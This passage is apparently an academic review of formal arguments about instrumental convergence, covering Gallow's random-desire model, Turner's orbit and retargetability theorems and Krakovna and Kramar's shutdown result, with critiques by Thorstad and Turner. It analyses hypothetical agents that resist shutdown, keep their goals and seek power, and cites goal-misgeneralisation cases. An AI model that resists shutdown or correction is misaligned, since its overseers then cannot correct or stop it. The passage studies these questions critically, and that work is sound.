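Another approach is to state a prior over goals at the outset and see what follows. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what she would choose if her desires were random. He models them with a function that assigns a number to each possible world, meaning a complete way things might turn out, and he assumes that she maximises expected utility. His prior satisfies three constraints:

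- The expected number is the same for every world. He calls it μ.
- For each world, the distribution is symmetric around μ, so being above it by some amount is as likely as being below it by that amount.
- The numbers for different worlds are independent.

He grants these assumptions for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold even when we know nothing about an agent's desires. But he says that training an agent for a task might well make a desire to perform that task more likely than other desires.

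Gallow's constraints neither imply exchangeability nor follow from it. They allow the numbers for one world to vary much more widely than those for another, which an exchangeable prior does not. They also rule out dependent rewards and skewed distributions, both of which an exchangeable prior can have. His stronger assumption that desires are "sampled normally" satisfies both the constraints and exchangeability, because the number for every world is then drawn independently from the same normal distribution.

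His central result about single decisions is that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because reflecting all her desires around μ, so that a world she values at μ + 3 moves to μ − 3, reverses every preference between two acts. By the second and third constraints, the reflected desires are exactly as likely as the originals. The argument doesn't permute worlds, so the acts need not resemble each other.

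Under Gallow's assumptions, death and the cherry in Pac-Man are equally likely to be the better outcome. This is compatible with the orbit theorems, which compare sets of options. Going right gives the agent the better of two fruits. If all three utilities come from the same continuous distribution, death is the best of the three with probability one-third, as in the orbit count.

Some biases appear even in single decisions once there are three or more acts. Gallow shows that, with normally sampled desires, Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. The reason is that averaging over several worlds pulls an act's expected utility towards μ, so the act is less likely to come out on top (and also less likely to come out at the bottom). If P_A(W) is the probability of world W given act A, the standard deviation of A's expected utility is proportional to

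√(Σ P_A(W)²).

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is 1 if its outcome is certain and about 0.71 if it is an even gamble between two worlds. In a choice between two certain acts and one such gamble, all leading to different worlds, Sia takes the gamble about 30.4% of the time and each certain act about 34.8% of the time, so the bias against the gamble is modest. Under the three constraints alone, when Sia has n acts to choose from, her chance of choosing any given one is at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three acts.

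The result about gambles concerns what he calls "grand world" decisions. In these, each act leads to worlds of its own, and Sia can care about how an outcome came about as well as what it is. In a "small world" decision, different acts could lead to the same world. He notes that Turner and colleagues, among others, start from small worlds. He prefers grand ones because real agents might care about the act itself. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to stop calculating to take over the world.

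When Sia faces a series of decisions, she also tends to make choices that give her more choices later. Suppose that on each of five days she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best. If her desires for the five prizes come from the same distribution, this happens 20% of the time, so she waits the other 80%. An orbit count gives the same four-to-one ratio. The 80% figure depends on the distributions being identical. If they were all normal but her desire for the first prize varied a hundred times as widely as her desires for the others, she would take it about 49.6% of the time, although the three constraints would still hold.

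The other bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep her present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will lead her to choose a. Even if she cares about whether her desires change, keeping them lets her choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the distributions are identical, the probability is exactly two-thirds, the same ratio as in the Pac-Man example.

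He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. He uses Russian roulette to show that having more choices is not the same as staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so she is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

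A short version of the game shows two of the biases Gallow describes. Suppose Sia can play at most two rounds before she must take the safe option, and we sample her desires from a normal distribution over the five possible worlds: safe at once, dead in the first round, safe after one round, dead in the second, and safe after two. She takes the safe option at once about 36% of the time and plays about 64% of the time. If her three plans (playing zero, one or two rounds) had certain outcomes, the figures would be one-third and two-thirds. The uncertainty of roulette counts slightly against playing, but the extra choice outweighs it. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which of these two biases would be stronger in a more complicated decision that a reader described.

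In this example, Gallow's prior also treats death as just another way for the world to be. Someone who thinks most goals are harder to achieve when dead will object that a realistic prior should give the two death worlds lower numbers on average. That may be correct, but it adds a substantive assumption about goals and breaks the symmetry that both Gallow and the orbit theorems rely on.

Gallow accepts that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but thinks the thesis is mostly false. He also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is very unlikely to say either. Thorstad takes Gallow's paper to show that nobody can establish a dangerous tendency to seek power without assuming more about what agents want. *Will artificial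 agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is somewhat more favourable to the thesis. It finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but concludes that the claim may have little predictive value, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. It finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

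In the same online discussion, Gallow said that the part of his argument open to objection is how he spreads probabilities over desires, since his account of rationality is standard expected utility theory. He asked anyone who objects to say which distribution to use instead. The orbit theorems don't identify one, because they hold for every exchangeable prior, including his own normal draws.

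## From optimal agents to training processes

Gallow's Sia and the agents in the 2021 theorems always choose an option that is best by their own standards, but trained systems often don't. The 2022 generalisation by Turner and Tadepalli covers any process that takes a parameter θ and produces outcomes.

The process can be a single choice, such as picking an ending in Pac-Man, or a training procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Because training is random, the same reward function can produce different policies on different runs. f(B | θ) is the probability that training with parameter θ produces an agent that ends up in B, averaged over training runs and any randomness in the environment. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policies it produces.

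### The conditions

A process is simply retargetable from A to B (definition 3.3) if a single permutation φ works for every parameter θ in the set Θ:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

The definition assumes that Θ is closed under permutation. The injection argument used for Pac-Man then shows that at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

The parameter does not have to describe a goal. One of the paper's examples is in effect a dial with six settings, where setting 1 makes Pac-Man die and every other setting makes him survive. Swapping 1 with any of the other five settings changes death to survival, so the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by five to one.

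Definition 3.5 covers n-fold claims like this one. For each orbit it asks for n permutations φ1, …, φn that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. This excludes irrelevant permutations. In Pac-Man, swapping the cherry with the apple turns (10, 5, 0) into (10, 0, 5), and death is still best.
2. The permuted parameters all belong to Θ. This excludes settings that nobody can use. If the dial had only settings 1 and 2, just one of the five swaps would count.
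3. Different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even from different starting points: φi·θ ≠ φj·θ′ whenever i ≠ j and both θ and θ′ favour A. This prevents double counting.

A process can meet these conditions for retargetability without responding to its parameter at all. An agent that always takes the cherry never favours death, so it has no death-favouring parameters to flip, and it counts as retargetable from death to survival for every n. So does an agent that picks one of the three endings at random, since it survives two times out of three whatever its utilities are. An agent that always dies fails the first condition. The definition therefore allows a process to favour B, but not A, regardless of its parameter.

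### Decision rules other than optimality

Many decision rules satisfy the conditions. The table shows the chance that Pac-Man dies under several rules, again with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Each of the three middle columns covers two of the six arrangements.

| Rule | Death has 10 | Death has 5 | Death has 0 | Arrangements favouring survival : death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best ending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 : 2 |
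| Pick the worst ending | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 : 2 |
| Draw two endings at random (repeats allowed), keep the better | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4 : 2 |
| Pick at random from the top half | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 : 2 |
| Pick any ending at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 : 0 |
| Always die | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 : 6 |

A quantiliser is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of its options. With three endings, the top half consists of the best ending and half of the middle one's share, so the quantiliser picks the best ending with probability 2/3.

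Proposition A.11 establishes the n-fold tendency for maximisers, minimisers, Boltzmann choosers, satisficers, quantilisers and agents that keep the best of k random draws. Theorem A.13 extends it to any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities and the number of options, including a rule that always picks the option with middling expected utility.

The theorem requires B to contain n copies of A, with swaps that leave the full set of options unchanged. Its proof uses two facts about these rules. Relabelling the options and the utilities together leaves the probabilities as they were, and adding options to a set never makes a choice from that set less likely. Suppose the agent favours A under u, and that φ maps A onto a copy of A inside B. Then

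f(B | φ·u) ≥ f(φ·A | φ·u) = f(A | u) > f(B | u) ≥ f(φ·A | u) = f(A | φ·u).

So the agent favours B under φ·u. Both equalities come from relabelling, and the second also uses the fact that applying φ twice changes nothing.

The same facts rule out double counting. Suppose that u and v both favour A, and that φ1·u and φ2·v are the same utility function. Let B1 be the copy of A that φ1 produces. The definition of n copies requires φ2 to leave B1 in place, so

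f(A | u) = f(B1 | φ1·u) = f(B1 | φ2·v) = f(B1 | v) ≤ f(B | v) < f(A | v).

Exchanging the roles of u and v gives f(A | v) < f(A | u), which is a contradiction.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that always dies, because that agent chooses an ending by its name and not by its utility. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry, the agent still picks death.

Having more options in B is not enough without the copies. Suppose going left still means certain death, but going right offers two gambles: a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, or the reverse. B then has two options and A has one. If one ending has utility 10 and the others 0, a maximiser goes right under two of the three arrangements. If two endings have utility 10 and the third has 0, it goes left under two of the three. In those two, certain death is worth 10 and the better gamble is worth only 7. So no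 claim about what a maximiser does under "most" arrangements holds for both orbits.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over its options, and the result for quantilisers is also restricted, since it covers only a uniform base distribution. If the base distribution gives death 80% and each fruit 10%, an agent that samples from the top half is more likely to die than survive under all six arrangements, because even when death is the worst ending, the two fruits fill only 20 of the top 50 percentage points and death fills the other 30. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency still holds if every option in B has at least as much base probability as every option in A, a condition this example violates.

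Theorem A.13 is discouraging for anyone hoping to avoid power-seeking by making an agent less ambitious, because replacing a maximiser with a satisficer leaves the orbit count tilted the same way. But the theorem also applies to minimisers and random choosers, so the tilt isn't evidence that an agent pursues anything competently. The tilt comes from the larger set of options and from a rule that treats all labels alike.

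### Montezuma's Revenge: the first action

To get from single choices to training, Turner and Tadepalli analyse Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which makes the game hard for learning algorithms. The player starts on a platform in the first room and can jump or move up, down, left or right.

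Let A be the action "down" and B the other four actions. Suppose an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If that action is "down", swapping its reward with that of each other action gives four permutations of the reward function under which the agent chooses from B instead. Permutations that favor B therefore outnumber those that favor A by four to one.

The agent need not know the rewards in advance. Consider a learner that has 100 trials in which to try the five actions. On most trials it takes the action that currently looks best, and with probability ε it explores. One try is enough for it to learn an action's exact reward. In the worst case it discovers the best action only by exploring, so the probability that it ends up choosing that action is at least

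1 − (1 − ε/4)^100.

If this probability is approximately 1, as the proof assumes, the learner is also four-fold retargetable. This assumption is reasonable for ε = 0.1, where the bound is about 92%. For ε = 0.01, the bound is only about 22%, so the argument requires a learner that explores enough.

A count over first actions is a poor predictor of whether an agent will survive. Suppose the agent will die unless it climbs down the ladder. A process that is retargetable over actions still tends to choose one of the other four actions, so the agent tends to die. If we instead permute rewards among future outcomes, most permutations favour climbing down, because that is how the agent reaches most outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli therefore regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, and less useful in practice, than retargetability over final outcomes.

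### The final screen

Next, let the reward depend only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps, with a separate number for every possible screen. Some of these screens can appear only if the agent has left the first room. Call that set O_leave, and call the remaining reachable screens O_stay. For an agent that always reaches a screen with the highest reward, leaving is favoured n-fold, where n is

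|O_leave| / |O_stay|, rounded down.

The paper doesn't calculate n. It argues that O_leave must be far larger, since leaving gives access to more rooms, more point totals and more combinations of items. The theorem rounds n down to a whole number because it counts only complete copies of A within B. With three outcomes in B and two in A, it gives n = 1, though the paper conjectures that 3/2 is correct.

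An agent might leave, come back, and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving, so an agent that finishes in O_stay has not necessarily stayed. Still, the probability that the agent stayed is at most the probability that it finishes in O_stay, and the probability that it left is at least the probability that it finishes in O_leave. The rule for combining a "most" claim with claims that hold for every member then extends the n-fold result to leaving the room.

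An agent that picks a final screen at random and then goes there also tends to leave, whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish this from acting at random, much as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. All the decision rules in the previous table assume that the agent can bring about whatever it picks. That is a large assumption in Montezuma's Revenge, where five actions over 1,000 steps make about 10^699 possible sequences. Nobody can check them all to find the best final screen, and a learning algorithm may never reach most of the screens.

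### Rewards for items

The last part of the analysis instead permutes feature weights, with one weight for each of the four kinds of item the agent can hold at the end.

An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with that of each of the other three items gives n = 3 for an agent that maximises this reward exactly. Proposition C.9 states the result for all weights, including negative ones, but the proof as written establishes it only for positive weights.

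Turner and Tadepalli's argument about trained agents is informal. They imagine an algorithm that can explore the first room and three more to its right, where there is a sword. All weights are positive and different. They reason that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two weights would then make the sword worth more, and the agent would leave to get it.

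The swap works as described if the agent has to choose between the two items. But the paper's list of inventories the agent can reach includes a sword together with a key:

| Weights | Key only (stays) | Sword only (leaves) | Both (leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 5, sword 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Key 2, sword 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

When both items are available, leaving is best in both rows for an agent that maximises reward, whatever the positive weights. The process meets the definition of simply retargetable because no arrangement of the weights favours staying, so none has to be flipped. Without the last column, the agent can't carry both items, and staying is best in one row and leaving in the other. Four different weights have 24 arrangements, and the key is worth more than the sword in exactly 12 of them, so swapping their weights proves only that staying and leaving are each best in half the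 arrangements. The process is simply retargetable in both cases, but leaving is best in a majority of arrangements only when the agent can carry both items.

At least one of the four weights must also be nonzero. If all four are zero, every permutation leaves them unchanged, and an agent trained without any reward would probably stay in the first room. Including this case in Θ would make the process fail even the simple definition.

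DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, gives the opposite result from the imagined explorer. Nair and colleagues had reported that it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the first key, and the agent needs a key to get out of the first room. DQN would then receive a reward of zero throughout training, whatever the four weights were, and would learn the same behaviour every time. No permutation of the weights could get it out of the room. (A score of zero makes this likely without quite proving it, since an agent could pick up the key during training and still fail to do so when tested.)

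They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm, to be much more retargetable. It is good at discovering distant parts of the game and remembering how to return to them, so changing the weights could change which items it goes for.

The support for these claims varies:

| What is permuted | Process | Result | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for first actions | Exact maximiser | four-fold | proof |
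| Rewards for first actions | Learner with 100 trials | four-fold | proof with an approximation |
| Rewards for final screens | Exact maximiser | n-fold, n not calculated | proof, given that O_leave is larger |
| Item weights | Exact maximiser | three-fold | proof for positive weights |
| Item weights | Explorer of four rooms | simply retargetable | informal argument |
| Item weights | DQN | not retargetable | inference from a published score |
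| Item weights | Go-Explore | highly retargetable | expectation |

None of this is an experiment. Nobody trained an agent under permuted item weights and recorded whether it left the room.

Experiments can at least show whether training responds to its objective. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares transformers trained with different rewards. Rewarding the final outcome produced behaviour closest to Bayes DP, the optimal policy for that outcome. Rewarding immediate progress at each step moved behaviour closest to a different policy, KG. A third reward scored individual steps but had the same optimal policies as the final-outcome reward, and behaviour stayed close to Bayes DP. These results suggest that changing which policies are optimal can change what a model learns to do. They do not test retargetability in the sense of definition 3.3, because the rewards were not permutations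 of one another.

### Whether better training is more retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, based on the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore, that more impressive training methods tend to be more retargetable. Their main reason is that a useful method has to work for many tasks. A method that could only produce room-cleaning robots would be much less useful than one that developers could use to train robots for any household job.

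They also describe a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a reward of 1 at the starting state and 0 elsewhere. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the rewards for the starting state and for completing the game are swapped, only a sufficiently strong algorithm responds by learning to play to the end, because a weak one never finds the reward and so can't learn to get it.

They extend this reasoning to the real world. In 2022 they wrote that training an agent was not yet dangerous, because reinforcement learning agents could not learn the complex action sequences needed to stop their designers from switching them off. Once training becomes capable enough, they expect most settings of the reward function to produce power-seeking agents. They also speculate that such agents would have internal goals, and that different rewards would instil different goals.

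The examples are good evidence that capability is necessary here. If the agent can't discover an outcome during training, rewarding that outcome won't affect what it learns.

Capability alone doesn't make a training process retargetable, though. Suppose the four item weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the agent can carry at most one item of each kind, and the designers add a fixed penalty of 20 for leaving the first room. Collecting all four items would gain the agent only 10, so an optimal agent stays in the first room under all 24 arrangements of the weights. A better algorithm would more reliably learn to stay. If we also permuted the penalty, we would include settings that reward leaving, and the count would change. Whether a capable process is retargetable therefore depends on which parts of its objective people actually vary.

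Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Their results may be irrelevant or no cause for concern if a system shares human interests, if its decisions are not retargetable, or if they are retargetable only over actions. An aligned robot might still resist being switched off, and its owners might want it to. The main theorem does not require a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli do not see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, and even for one video game the proofs take several pages.

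They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a process that approaches one with an n-fold tendency as it runs for longer will have that tendency after some finite time. This would cover planning algorithms that stop before reaching the optimal policy. The conditions would have to deal with ties. If the limiting process were exactly indifferent between A and B under every parameter, it would satisfy the definition, but an approximation that always slightly favoured A would fail it at every finite time.

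### What the majority is a majority of

For a training process, "most" refers to settings of the reward parameter. A three-fold claim about item weights in Montezuma's Revenge can therefore hold even if fewer than three-quarters of trained agents leave. Suppose that under 18 of the 24 arrangements, training produces an agent that leaves with probability 51%, and under the other six, one that leaves with probability 1%. The claim holds for this orbit, but if developers picked an arrangement at random, the agent would leave 38.5% of the time.

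The theorem requires only the probability of each result under each setting, so it applies without any account of the agent's goals. The count does not range over goals inside the trained models either. An agent that leaves the room may have learned to value swords or to move right whenever a door is open, and f(B | θ) is the same in both cases.

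## The step from orbit counts to learned goals

A count over reward settings doesn't tell us what an agent wants after training with the one setting its developers chose. To get from orbit counts to a forecast about that agent, we need an argument with roughly these premises:

1. The agent learns a goal that a reward function over states can represent, and it pursues that goal competently.
2. Training leaves several such reward functions open.
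3. Among those left open, the agent is about as likely to learn one reward function as to learn its permuted versions.
4. In some new situation, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most of these permuted versions.

The conclusion is that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in that situation.

The theorems of 2021 and 2022 support only the last premise, and they don't restrict the count to goals that training leaves open. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, work through the whole argument. They assume the agent learns a reward function drawn uniformly from those that fit its training, then prove that most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown in a certain kind of new situation. They rely on research into goal misgeneralisation for the claim that training leaves goals open. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues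 an unintended goal in a new situation even though its feedback during training was correct.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one available. The best action in an unvisited state can differ from one of these reward functions to another.

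In one example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the rewards were compatible with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

The orbit argument needs the set of reward functions that remain after training to contain the relevant permutations of each function in it. Training rules out many permutations, but Krakovna and Kramar find the relevant ones among the states the agent never visited. Changing the reward of an unvisited state doesn't change any reward the agent received, so they conclude that permuting the unvisited rewards always produces another training-compatible function.

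### The theorem and a small case

In the new situation, one action is certain to lead to a terminal shutdown state, and the others lead elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, that the agent cannot return to any training state, and that it discounts later rewards only slightly. They call a state recurrent if some policy is certain to keep returning to it.

In a small example, the agent starts training at state T. From there it can go to G or H, where it must then stay. G has reward 4 and H has reward 0, and the agent learns to go to G. After training, developers put it in a new state, N, from which it can shut down (Off) or enter one of two rooms, X and Y, and stay forever. A reward function fits the training as long as G's reward is at least as high as H's, so the rewards at Off, X and Y can take any value.

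Suppose these three rewards are 6, 2 and 1 in some order. The agent collects the reward at Off once, but it collects a room's reward at every step. Leaving out a factor of γ that all the options share, the values are:

| Reward at Off | Rewards in the rooms | Arrangements | Value of shutting down | Value of the better room, γ = 0.5 | Value of the better room, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
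| 2 | 6 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 60 |
| 1 | 6 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 60 |

At γ = 0.5, shutting down is best in two of the six arrangements. At γ = 0.9 it is never best.

The proof uses V, the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a recurrent state. If V is greater than 1 and shutting down is optimal, then Off must have a higher reward than the recurrent state, because otherwise the agent would gain more by visiting that state repeatedly. Swapping the two rewards gives the higher one to the recurrent state, so shutting down is no longer optimal. With n recurrent states of this kind, there are n swaps. As in the three-quarters result for End, the sets of goals they produce never overlap, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. In the example, n is 2, and the share at γ = 0.5 is exactly two-thirds.

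As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for every recurrent state the agent can reach with certainty, so distant states also begin to count. For example, a state that the agent first reaches on its eleventh step and never leaves has V greater than 1 once γ exceeds about 0.835.

The strict version of the argument has one small exception. If Off and every state reachable from N have reward 0, all the agent's options tie and swapping rewards changes nothing.

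### How much comes from the model of shutdown

Turner and colleagues let an agent that has shut down go on collecting the terminal state's reward at every step. Krakovna and Kramar let it collect that reward only once, which makes a large difference. If the rewards at Off, X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is best with the following probabilities:

| How often the agent collects Off's reward | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
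|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Once | 1/12 | 1/300 |

The permutations account for the drop from certainty to one-third. The rest of the drop comes from assuming that a running agent keeps collecting rewards and a switched-off agent does not. That assumption may be a sensible model of shutdown, but it is separate from any symmetry among goals.

It also explains why the rewards cannot be negative. If the three rewards are −6, −2 and −1, shutting down is best in all six arrangements at γ = 0.9, because it ends the losses. Designers sometimes give an agent a small penalty for each step so that it finishes quickly, and an agent that had learned to dislike every step would have a reason to switch itself off. Adding the same number to every state's reward can reverse the result here, but it never changes the best policy in the model of Turner and colleagues, so the sign of the rewards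 doesn't matter there.

Krakovna and Kramar require that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to training states. They also need, but do not list, the condition that the agent cannot get from training states to the states whose rewards increase. Without it, not every permutation remains compatible with training. Suppose T has a door to X that the agent never used. The trained agent's choice of G is then best only if X's reward is at most 4, which rules out the two arrangements with 6 at X. Both favour staying on, so at γ = 0.5 the count goes from four against two to two against two.

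The missing condition holds when the new situation is a separate level of a game. It can fail for a robot that trained in one building and never entered some of its rooms, because the robot's choice not to enter them is evidence about its goal.

The theorem therefore covers a sharp break between training and deployment. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with agents that do not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is. It too models shutdown with states that an agent cannot leave.

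### Whether the remaining goals are equally likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that learned goals are drawn uniformly. Suppose you come across somebody's pet albino snake, unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. You have never been in this situation, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you have learned from other situations not to steal or to harm animals. If all goals that fit past experience were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each bad option added.

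Thorstad argues that trained models, like people, learn features such as "snake" and "theft" that also apply to cases they have never seen, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He thinks an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests could likewise apply that lesson in a new state.

The uniform draw suits one kind of learner, an agent that stores a separate learned reward for every state, starts with independent random values from a single distribution, and updates only the entries for states it visits. After training, the entries for unvisited states are still random, and every arrangement of them is equally likely. A neural network, by contrast, uses the same parameters for many states, so training on one state also changes how it treats others.

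Thorstad is right that the uniform draw is implausible for such networks. But this does not show that they would accept shutdown, since shared features can also lead a network to pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. The CoinRun agent had learned about features of its levels and still pursued the wrong feature. In another paper, Thorstad argues that as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, they misgeneralise less often and less badly. He points out that any current language model can explain why an agent in a game about opening chests should not just collect keys. This ability is evidence that a model understands the goal, but we also need to know whether the model will pursue it.

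A more realistic permutation in CoinRun swaps features instead of states. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so a reward function with weight 1 on the coin and 0 on the end fits the data as well as one with the weights swapped. Yet the agent behaved as though it had learned to value the end of the level. Symmetry in the training data therefore does not guarantee that both reward functions are equally likely to be learned, because one feature may be easier for the learning algorithm to pick up.

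The argument can hold even if some goals are more likely than others. By the n/K bound, if there are 1,000 suitable recurrent states and each swapped goal is at least a hundredth as likely as the original, the odds are at least ten to one in favour of avoiding shutdown. Someone who rejects the uniform draw can therefore accept the conclusion, but needs evidence about how unequal the chances are.

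*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as replacing the idealised assumption of optimality with one of training-compatibility, which is still an idealisation. That seems fair, but the change is progress, because the earlier theorems counted goals that no sensible training run could produce, whereas this one counts only goals that fit the training. The result doesn't explain how learning algorithms arrive at one goal rather than another that fits equally well.

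Even if the whole argument held, a conclusion about catastrophe would also require that such situations be common and that the agent's behaviour in them be catastrophic. Thorstad points out that Krakovna and Kramar argue for neither claim.

### An agent and its permuted values

In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad questions whether an orbit gives any information about an agent. He considers an agent in the eight-state environment that values End at 3, L1 and L2 at 2, R1 and R2 at 1, and everything else at 0. He writes these values, with End first, as (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), and an agent with them shuts down. Exchanging the 3 with a 1 in the right-hand room gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), which favours going right, and exchanging the 3 with a 2 in the left-hand room favours going left.

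This orbit has 8!/(2! × 2! × 3!) = 1,680 members. For agents that maximise average reward, shutting down is strictly best in 321 of them, or about 19%.

Thorstad calls facts of this kind "motivationally inert". The agent acts on the values it has, and the other 1,679 members of the orbit don't affect its decision. He thinks the most natural way to make the count relevant is to read it as a claim about luck. On this reading, the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values, so if we trained many such agents, many would avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies with the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. There was never a serious possibility that he would have the swapped values.

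This is a good objection to inferring an agent's behaviour from its orbit alone. But forecasts are usually about agents that nobody has trained yet, or whose values nobody knows. A forecaster who doesn't know whether an agent values End at 3 or at 1 has to consider both, so permuted values can matter to the forecast even though they don't affect the agent's own decision. How much they matter depends on how likely each one is, which the orbit doesn't specify.

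In the discussion section of their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues suggested that even designers who choose reward functions with care may find it hard to specify members of an orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking. If so, the harmless members would be less likely to be chosen than if every member were equally likely, and the forecast would be worse than the theorem suggests. However, this claim doesn't follow from the theorem, because counting the members of an orbit doesn't measure how hard each one is to specify. In his 2024 paper on the theorems, Thorstad similarly objects that choosing the right reward function may be difficult, but "this must be argued for, not assumed".

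His own example partly supports the suggestion. The value vector with 3 at End is easy to specify, but the resulting agent is useless because it switches itself off at the first opportunity. Developers want an agent that works until someone asks it to stop. No reward function on the eight states can express this, because the states don't record whether anyone has asked.

Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it but will drop it when told to. To model this, we could replace each running state with two, one before a request to stop and one after, and give the first a high reward and the second a low one. This pattern is rare in an orbit, since most permutations destroy it, but it can be described in a sentence. It is an open question whether training can reliably instil this pattern, and we can't infer the answer from its rarity in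 the orbit. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which whether language models allowed themselves to be shut down depended heavily on how clearly they were told to allow it, which suggests that requests can at least influence behaviour.

Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability result is another reply. If developers can redirect a training process from one goal to many others, the other members of the orbit are real possibilities, but only for developers who choose other settings. If the chosen setting reliably produces an agent that accepts shutdown, the theorem gives no reason to expect that setting to produce a different kind of agent.

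Krakovna and Kramar's argument applies more directly to the claim about luck than the other replies do, because it concerns different goals that could result from the same training. They show that permuted goals can fit the same training, but they have to assume that the agent could easily have learned those goals.

### Turner's later reservations

Turner has become one of the strongest critics of applying his own theorems to trained agents. In his 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that a network trained with reward need not try to maximise it.

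When Krakovna posted her argument online in 2023, Turner objected that its assumptions were unlikely to hold for real networks. He also disliked the phrase "training-compatible goal set" because it might encourage readers to treat the training signal as something the agent wants. He said he regretted the thousands of hours he spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. He still thought power-seeking was reasonably likely, but not for the reasons in Krakovna's argument.

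Another commenter replied that a policy can be optimal for a reward function without storing that function anywhere. Krakovna agreed and loosened her wording to refer to an implicit representation of the outcomes the agent favours. She added that the result was intended for standard reinforcement learning, not large language models.

The commenter's point preserves the premise that a reward function can represent the agent's goal, but makes that premise much weaker. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so some reward function fits any policy. The argument then depends mostly on the claim that the goals not ruled out are about equally likely.

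Turner also argued against that claim. He had studied a network trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it tended to head for that corner and look for cheese there. A reward function drawn at random from all the compatible ones would almost never produce this behaviour, but Turner had predicted something like it by asking what training had reinforced.

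Krakovna replied that the set can still predict a tendency to seek power, even if it does not predict an agent's behaviour in general. This is possible, because the shutdown result needs approximate symmetry only between the shutdown state and the recurrent states. But if an agent's behaviour in new situations depends on what training reinforced, its response to shutdown might too. An agent repeatedly rewarded for removing obstacles might treat an off switch as another obstacle, but it might comply with shutdown if it had instead been rewarded for stopping on command.

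On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to his post on the pixel-flipping environment. He called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. He was less critical of the 2022 paper, which he said treated reward functions more realistically. He had said in a separate post that this paper, unlike the earlier one, might apply to realistic agents and training processes.

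Turner (2024) made his most general statement on 5 March 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He described himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them. He said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly believed that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. His remaining worries included people deliberately building autonomous agents for large projects, misuse by states and the concentration of power.

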